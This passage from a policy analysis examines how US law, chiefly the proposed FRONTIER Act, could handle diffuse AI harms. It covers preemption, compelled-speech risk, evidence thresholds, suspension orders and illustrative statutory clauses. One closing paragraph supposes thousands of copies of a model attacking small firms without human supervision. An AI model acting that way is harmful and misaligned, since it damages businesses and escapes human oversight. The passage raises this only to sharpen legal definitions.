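Free-speech challenges are a more serious threat. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that two California reporting duties probably violated the First Amendment. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The court saw both as forcing companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. The assessments went to the state and did not have to be published, so keeping reports confidential doesn't remove the First Amendment risk.

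A count of deaths or dollars is closer to the plain factual disclosure that courts usually allow. A count of "replies that encourage a delusion" is more exposed to legal challenge, because someone has to judge the content of speech. If the agency defines the harm narrowly and an auditor does the judging, the developer passes on a figure instead of giving an opinion, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A drafter who wants a law to survive should therefore start with harms that have a clear outcome.

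### What the FRONTIER Act would block

Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, could decide whether states may adopt an aggregate test at all. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the bill summary that Ripon Advance quoted. The June draft it grew out of would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Section 9 of the bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

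| Area | Limited to catastrophic risk? | Effect on a state aggregate test |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private disclosure | Yes | A duty to publish the prevalence of diffuse harm probably survives |
| Outside audits | Yes | Audits of diffuse harm probably survive |
| Incident reports to government | Not entirely; it includes "safety or security incidents" | A duty to notify an agency may not survive |

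Together, the first two rows leave room for states to address diffuse harm. The bill defines catastrophic risk by a single incident, which keeps diffuse harm out of federal law but also out of the areas where the bill preempts state law.

The third row is risky for a state because the bill doesn't define "safety incident", and its examples include the "material failure of a safety mitigation". A developer could argue that a jump in harmful replies is such a failure. A state could reply that a quarterly rate isn't an incident, which seems the better reading, but it might lose. It is safer to require developers to publish the figure and let the agency read the published version.

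The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean that existing state laws stay in force, but the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those the bill would displace.

States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, so the California and Florida suits could probably continue. They could also regulate companies and people that use or deploy AI, as long as the rules put no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. A state rule requiring an expected-harm estimate before release might not meet that condition. States could also protect minors from harms such as content that promotes self-harm, so a prevalence rule limited to under-18s would be the most likely to be allowed.

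Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Secretary of Commerce. The FTC could still act against a million small frauds, since they are not a catastrophic risk under the bill.

Nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules as compelled speech, the ban on state rules could remain, and neither level of government would be collecting the information. One added sentence could fix that. Another could settle the status of aggregate harm:

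> An illustrative amendment, which is not in any bill, would add this to the end of section 9(c): "(5) require a developer to estimate, publish or report harm that does not arise from a single incident, including harm that results from the failure of a safety mitigation."

### Fitting an aggregate test around other laws

A state or federal drafter can avoid most of the duplication with four provisions. One is a savings clause, which lists the laws that the statute leaves unchanged. It should preserve private claims and consumer law, and should say that staying below the threshold is not a defense in court. Otherwise a threshold meant to trigger a report could become permission to cause harm up to that amount.

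A lead regulator would receive the figures and pass them to the others, which would keep their own powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could similarly opt in to receive certain federal reports. The lead agency could neglect subjects it doesn't understand. An office that specialises in cyberattacks may not be the best judge of suicide data, for example, so the agencies that know a subject should write the definitions for it.

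Developers should get credit for reports they file under other laws. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies file incident reports under several EU laws through a single portal. Credit should depend on whether the other report measures the same thing, so a count of crisis referrals shouldn't satisfy a duty to count harmful replies.

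The last provision is a residual trigger, which applies only to harm that is not counted under any other law. It should exclude harm only if another law requires the developer to estimate the total. If it excluded all harm that another law "covers", it would exclude nearly everything, because other laws already cover fraud and encouragement of suicide.

> *This illustrative clause is not in any bill.* (a) This Act does not limit any other law or any person's right to sue. Harm is not lawful merely because it falls below a threshold in this Act. (b) The lead agency shall receive all estimates under this Act and share them with any agency responsible for the harm concerned. The responsible agency shall write the definition of that harm. (c) A developer may submit a report that it filed under another law if the report uses an equivalent definition, period and method. (d) If no other law requires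 a developer to estimate the yearly total of a listed harm across all products that use its models, the developer shall publish such an estimate. (e) A developer's business customers shall give it the summary figures it needs for paragraph (d), without identifying any user. (f) If federal law preempts a duty to notify the agency, the duty to publish still applies.

The fifty companion apps built on one model would each still report to California, and paragraph (e) would let the developer see that they share a fault. Paragraph (d) would cover fraud immediately. For sexualised images on a platform covered by the DSA, a developer could submit its EU assessment only if it contained a number, which the DSA doesn't require.

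## Which legal duties could each test support?

A report filed because of a false alarm takes up some of the developer's staff time, but if an official suspends a model because of one, hundreds of millions of people may lose a tool they use every day. The same unreliable measurement could therefore justify requiring a report but not a suspension, so a drafter has to choose each trigger together with its consequence.

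One way to decide how much certainty a duty requires is to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. The duty is worth imposing if the probability that the harm is real exceeds this minimum:

minimum probability = cost of the duty ÷ harm it would prevent

The earlier model has 400 million users and assists $1.2 billion in fraud a year, and a $20 million safeguard would prevent $60 million of the losses. Suppose an audit to find out whether the safeguard would work costs $2 million, and the model is worth $1 a month to each user.

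| Duty | Cost | Harm prevented if the finding is right | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit that leads to the safeguard | $2 million | $40 million, after paying for the safeguard | 5% |
| The safeguard itself | $20 million | $60 million | 33% |
| Suspension for 90 days | $1.2 billion | About $300 million at most | None is high enough |

Better evidence would not change the result in the last row. Even if auditors had traced every fraud to the model, users would lose four times as much from a full suspension as it saved, and many criminals would switch to another model. Suspending one feature that swindlers rely on might still be worthwhile. The formula is only a rough guide, since it measures deaths and convenience in the same unit. It also doesn't work for fines, which partly punish past conduct.

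### Seven duties, from lightest to heaviest

| Duty | Certainty required | Who has to prove it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | None | Nobody | Staff time, some loss of privacy | No other test can work |
| Reporting | Reasonable suspicion | Nobody; the developer reports what it knows | A wasted report, perhaps bad publicity | Officials find out late |
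| Inclusion in the safety framework | A plausible route to the harm | The agency, when it lists the harm | Planning for a minor risk | No plan when the harm appears |
| Independent audit | A measured warning sign | The agency | Fees, and strangers reading private conversations | A fault stays hidden |
| Required mitigation | More likely than not | The agency, for both the harm and the remedy | A worse product for everyone | Preventable injuries continue |
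| Fines | More likely than not that the developer broke a known rule | The agency | Punishment of a company that obeyed the law | Little reason to comply |
| Suspension | Clear and convincing evidence, except in an emergency | The agency | Millions of people lose a useful product | Severe harm continues |

"Clear and convincing" is a US standard of proof between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one.

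The burden of proof is hard to assign because the developer usually holds the data. If the agency has to prove everything, a developer benefits from keeping poor records. If the developer instead has to prove that a chatbot with 400 million users harms nobody, it will almost always fail. The best compromise is probably to leave the burden on the agency but let it assume the worst about any records the developer withholds.

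### The light version: a plan the developer writes

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarised the three enacted state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties all belong in the lighter half of the table. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write and follow its own framework. Brookings explained that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and that companies must give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns.

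A legislature could add diffuse harm to this arrangement with one sentence requiring the framework to explain how the developer measures each listed harm and what it will do if the harm increases. For example, a developer might promise to withdraw an update within seven days if harmful replies rise by 20%. All three tests are good enough for this purpose because a bad estimate leads only to a bad plan, which the developer can revise.

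The weakness is that a developer can comply easily by promising little. If its chatbot gives harmful replies in 0.07% of conversations and its framework sets the limit at 10%, the rate can rise more than a hundredfold and the developer will still pass every compliance check. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that outside reviewers would check most large developers only for compliance with their chosen framework. Only "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to show a licensed reviewer that their safety practices were adequate.

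### A limit the developer can find in advance

A government has to give a company fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing it. In 2012 the US Supreme Court threw out indecency rulings against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because regulators had not warned them that a brief expletive or a moment of nudity could break the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly wants "clear standards" and a defined procedure before anyone restricts or pauses a model.

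A prevalence trigger can meet this requirement fairly easily. If the agency has defined a harmful reply and set a ceiling, the developer can measure its own rate and compare it with the ceiling. A yearly total has an exact limit, but a developer that can't see the people its users harm doesn't know whether the total has reached $200 million or $2 billion. An expected-harm test is the worst basis for a fine, because two competent assessors could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

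If the counting window is rolling, fining a developer for its total can also penalize it after the harm has stopped. Suppose the $1.2 billion in fraud is spread evenly over the year, and the developer then stops all of it overnight. The total falls by $100 million a month, so it stays above $1 billion for another two months. At $1 million a day, the developer would owe about $60 million in fines for those two months.

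Fines should therefore depend on what the developer does. The developer can know in advance that it must measure, report honestly and obey an order, and it controls whether it does. The FRONTIER Act mostly works this way and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency and reporting rules.

### The heavy version: an order to suspend a model

Section 8 of the same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the single-incident test applies. The procedure has these steps:

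1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding, which lasts 90 days.
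4. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but they could not otherwise review it until a final order replaced it. The order could cover a single use or group of users, and by default it would also cover modified copies of the model.

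"Adequate evidence" is a low standard for such a severe measure, but the short time limits partly make up for it. Without such a measure, the government may also improvise with laws written for other purposes. LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the Commerce Department for restricting the model Fable through export controls, which were not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

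### If a yearly total could set off the order

If Congress changed the bill so that $1 billion in scattered losses over 12 months counted as a catastrophic risk, much of section 8 would no longer make sense.

The word "imminent" would no longer limit the power, because a continuing harm is always "present". Gomez and colleagues met the same problem when they applied incident rules to standing conditions. A similar rule based on expected harm could cover almost every popular chatbot, so the Secretary could suspend nearly any of them at any time, including to retaliate against a company that had annoyed the government.

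The time limits would also fail. If a model contributed to $2 billion in fraud a year and the Secretary suspended it completely, the 12-month total would still be about $1.5 billion when the first 90-day order expired, and about $1 billion six months after the suspension began. The Secretary could cite that total as a reason to renew the order even though the model had assisted no fraud since the order began. Any order about diffuse harm should depend on the current rate of harm.

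A 30-day limit for deciding a challenge may be enough to examine one cyberattack, but it is much too short to sample frauds, work out which ones the model made easier and let the developer dispute the results. The Secretary would probably have to decide on weak evidence.

Acting first and hearing the developer later is also harder to justify. Gomez and colleagues gave three conditions that together justify escalating a case before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Scattered fraud meets only the last. Sixty deaths a year are irreversible, and about seven more people would die during a 45-day delay, but an order to fix the faulty behaviour could save those people without taking the model away from everyone else.

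### Three harms under three tests

In the table, the first two tests use a threshold of $1 billion or 50 deaths, and the prevalence trigger uses a ceiling or a 20% rise.

| | Total over 12 months | Expected harm | Prevalence | Heaviest duty the evidence supports now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Unknown for any single developer | Central estimate for cybercrime is far above $1 billion; the low end may be below it | Unknown, and many scam messages look innocent | Investigation, including an audit |
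| Sexualised images from Grok | Not met in dollars or deaths | No result unless the law puts a price on each image | Met within days | Required mitigation |
| Chatbot users in crisis | Unknown; nobody has a credible count of deaths | No credible estimate | Warning signs are common, but the rate of harmful replies is unpublished | Reporting and an audit |

The tests give different results because they measure different stages of the harm. Developers can't see fraud losses, but researchers can forecast them from crime statistics. But the forecast can't show which developer's safeguards failed, and it covers cybercrime in general rather than the investment scams that account for most reported AI-related losses.

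With Grok, much of the harm was complete once the account had posted the image, so counting outputs was enough. A dollar test can't be applied until someone puts a price on the harm, and that price determines the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were 3 million images. At $300 each, the harm would be $900 million, and at $350 each, it would be $1.05 billion. US federal law lets some victims of a disclosed intimate image claim $150,000 without proving a loss, although it would not cover many of Grok's pictures. At that amount, about 6,700 victims would bring the harm to $1 billion.

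Chatbot conversations are an intermediate case. A reply that encourages suicide is bad in itself, and auditors can count such replies, but the worst harm happens later, outside the conversation. Of the three triggers, therefore, only the prevalence trigger could soon produce a usable answer, although it would measure the chatbot's behaviour rather than deaths.

Gomez and colleagues warned that scoring deaths, distress, loss of dignity and damage to democracy on one scale treats very different things as comparable. Thresholds then favour whatever is easiest to count. Their example is a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people but falls below both of SB 53's thresholds.

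It is better for a legislature to count each harm in a natural unit, such as images of real people or harmful replies, than to convert everything to dollars. It can then decide separately what each count should lead to, without deciding how many images equal a death. Converting to dollars would hide that comparison without resolving it. The legislature still has to choose the numbers, and those choices are political.

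### A design in three stages

A staged law can use weak evidence to get better evidence. The clause below first requires data from every large developer, then allows an investigation when any test gives a warning, and requires a finding before anyone has to change a product.

> *This illustrative clause is not in any bill.* (a) Every quarter, a large frontier developer shall publish the prevalence of each listed harm, and its best estimate of the harm over the past 12 months, in the agency's standard format. This duty requires no finding of harm. (b) The agency may investigate if prevalence exceeds the agency's ceiling or rises by at least 20%, or if the upper end of an estimate of yearly or expected harm exceeds $1 billion. It may demand records, question staff and appoint an auditor. If it decides not to investigate, it shall publish its reasons within 60 days. (c) The agency may order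 a developer to reduce a listed harm only after a hearing and a written finding that, more likely than not, the developer's models materially contribute to the harm above a level the agency set in advance, and the required measure would do more good than harm. The developer may instead use another measure that it proves is equally effective. (d) An order lapses after 12 months unless the agency makes a new finding based on the latest quarter's data. A court may review any order. (e) The agency may fine a developer for withholding or falsifying data or for disobeying an order, but not for the amount of harm. (f) If a feature is producing images that are illegal to publish, the agency may restrict that feature for up to 14 days before a hearing. (g) This section does not authorise the suspension of a whole model.

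Fraud would probably reach paragraph (b) immediately because the upper end of the estimate is high. It might stay there for a long time, until police or auditors could link enough losses to one developer's models. For chatbot users in crisis, the quarterly figures would provide the missing rate of harmful replies.

Officials need powers to compel information at the investigation stage. *Congress moves at tech pace* argued that the FRONTIER Act would create a reporting desk with "no detectives", because officials could not issue subpoenas. That slightly overstates the gap, since officials could order extra assessments of very large developers and see the unredacted results. They would have no comparable power over smaller frontier developers.

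The same commentary contrasted the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes under a statute, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statutory basis. The government dissolved the cyber board in January 2025 while the board was investigating a major telecoms breach. A legislature that wants investigations to continue under a hostile administration should also establish the investigating body in the statute.

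This design could take 225 days: 90 to collect a quarter's data, 15 for the report, 90 for the investigation and 30 for the hearing. If the eventual order required the safeguard that prevents $60 million in fraud a year, the delay would cost victims about $37 million. That loss seems acceptable for the sake of getting the finding right.

Waiting for the ordinary procedure would not have been acceptable for Grok, whose account posted millions of images in under two weeks. Paragraph (f) is meant for such cases, but it would cover only the illegal images. Many of the pictures of adults in swimwear would still have been left to the ordinary procedure, unless the legislature made them illegal first.

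### A wider definition or a separate law?

A drafter could put all of this into the definition of catastrophic risk or into a separate title or statute. The strongest argument for leaving the definition alone is that it controls much more than which harms a developer has to consider. In the FRONTIER Act, widening it would have at least three effects that supporters of an aggregate test would not want:

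- **Other federal agencies could lose power.** Since only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, a developer could argue that the FTC had lost the power to order safeguards against mass fraud.
- **States could lose power.** A wider definition would extend the bill's ban on new state disclosure and audit rules to diffuse harm.
- **Careless auditors would be safer from lawsuits.** Licensed reviewers would be immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophic risk that materialises. With a wider definition, fraud victims could not sue a reviewer that had negligently missed the problem.

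A wider definition could also distract developers from the disasters that current laws address. A team that has to assess fraud, dependence and biological weapons in the same document may spend most of its time on whichever risk produces the most data.

Adding every small harm to the FRONTIER Act's central definition could also lose the bill political support. Its supporters have promoted it as "a targeted bill", as Representative Scott Peters called it in a statement on Capitol Releases. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

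The main risk of a separate law is that it never passes. Developers would then continue to study sudden catastrophes in detail, but nobody would have to add up the other harms. A separate title in the same statute reduces this risk and could reuse the existing definitions of a frontier developer and arrangements for secure access to data. It would need its own triggers, powers and list of harms, and it should expressly leave the emergency power and the scope of preemption unchanged.

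The catastrophic definition should include one kind of scattered harm. If thousands of copies of a model attack small firms without human supervision and together do $1 billion in damage, the attacks may be as sudden and as hard to stop as one large attack. Adding "or a series of incidents with the same apparent root cause within any 30 days" would make clear that such attacks count. Ordinary fraud by human users would remain excluded because the list of dangerous conduct would still apply.
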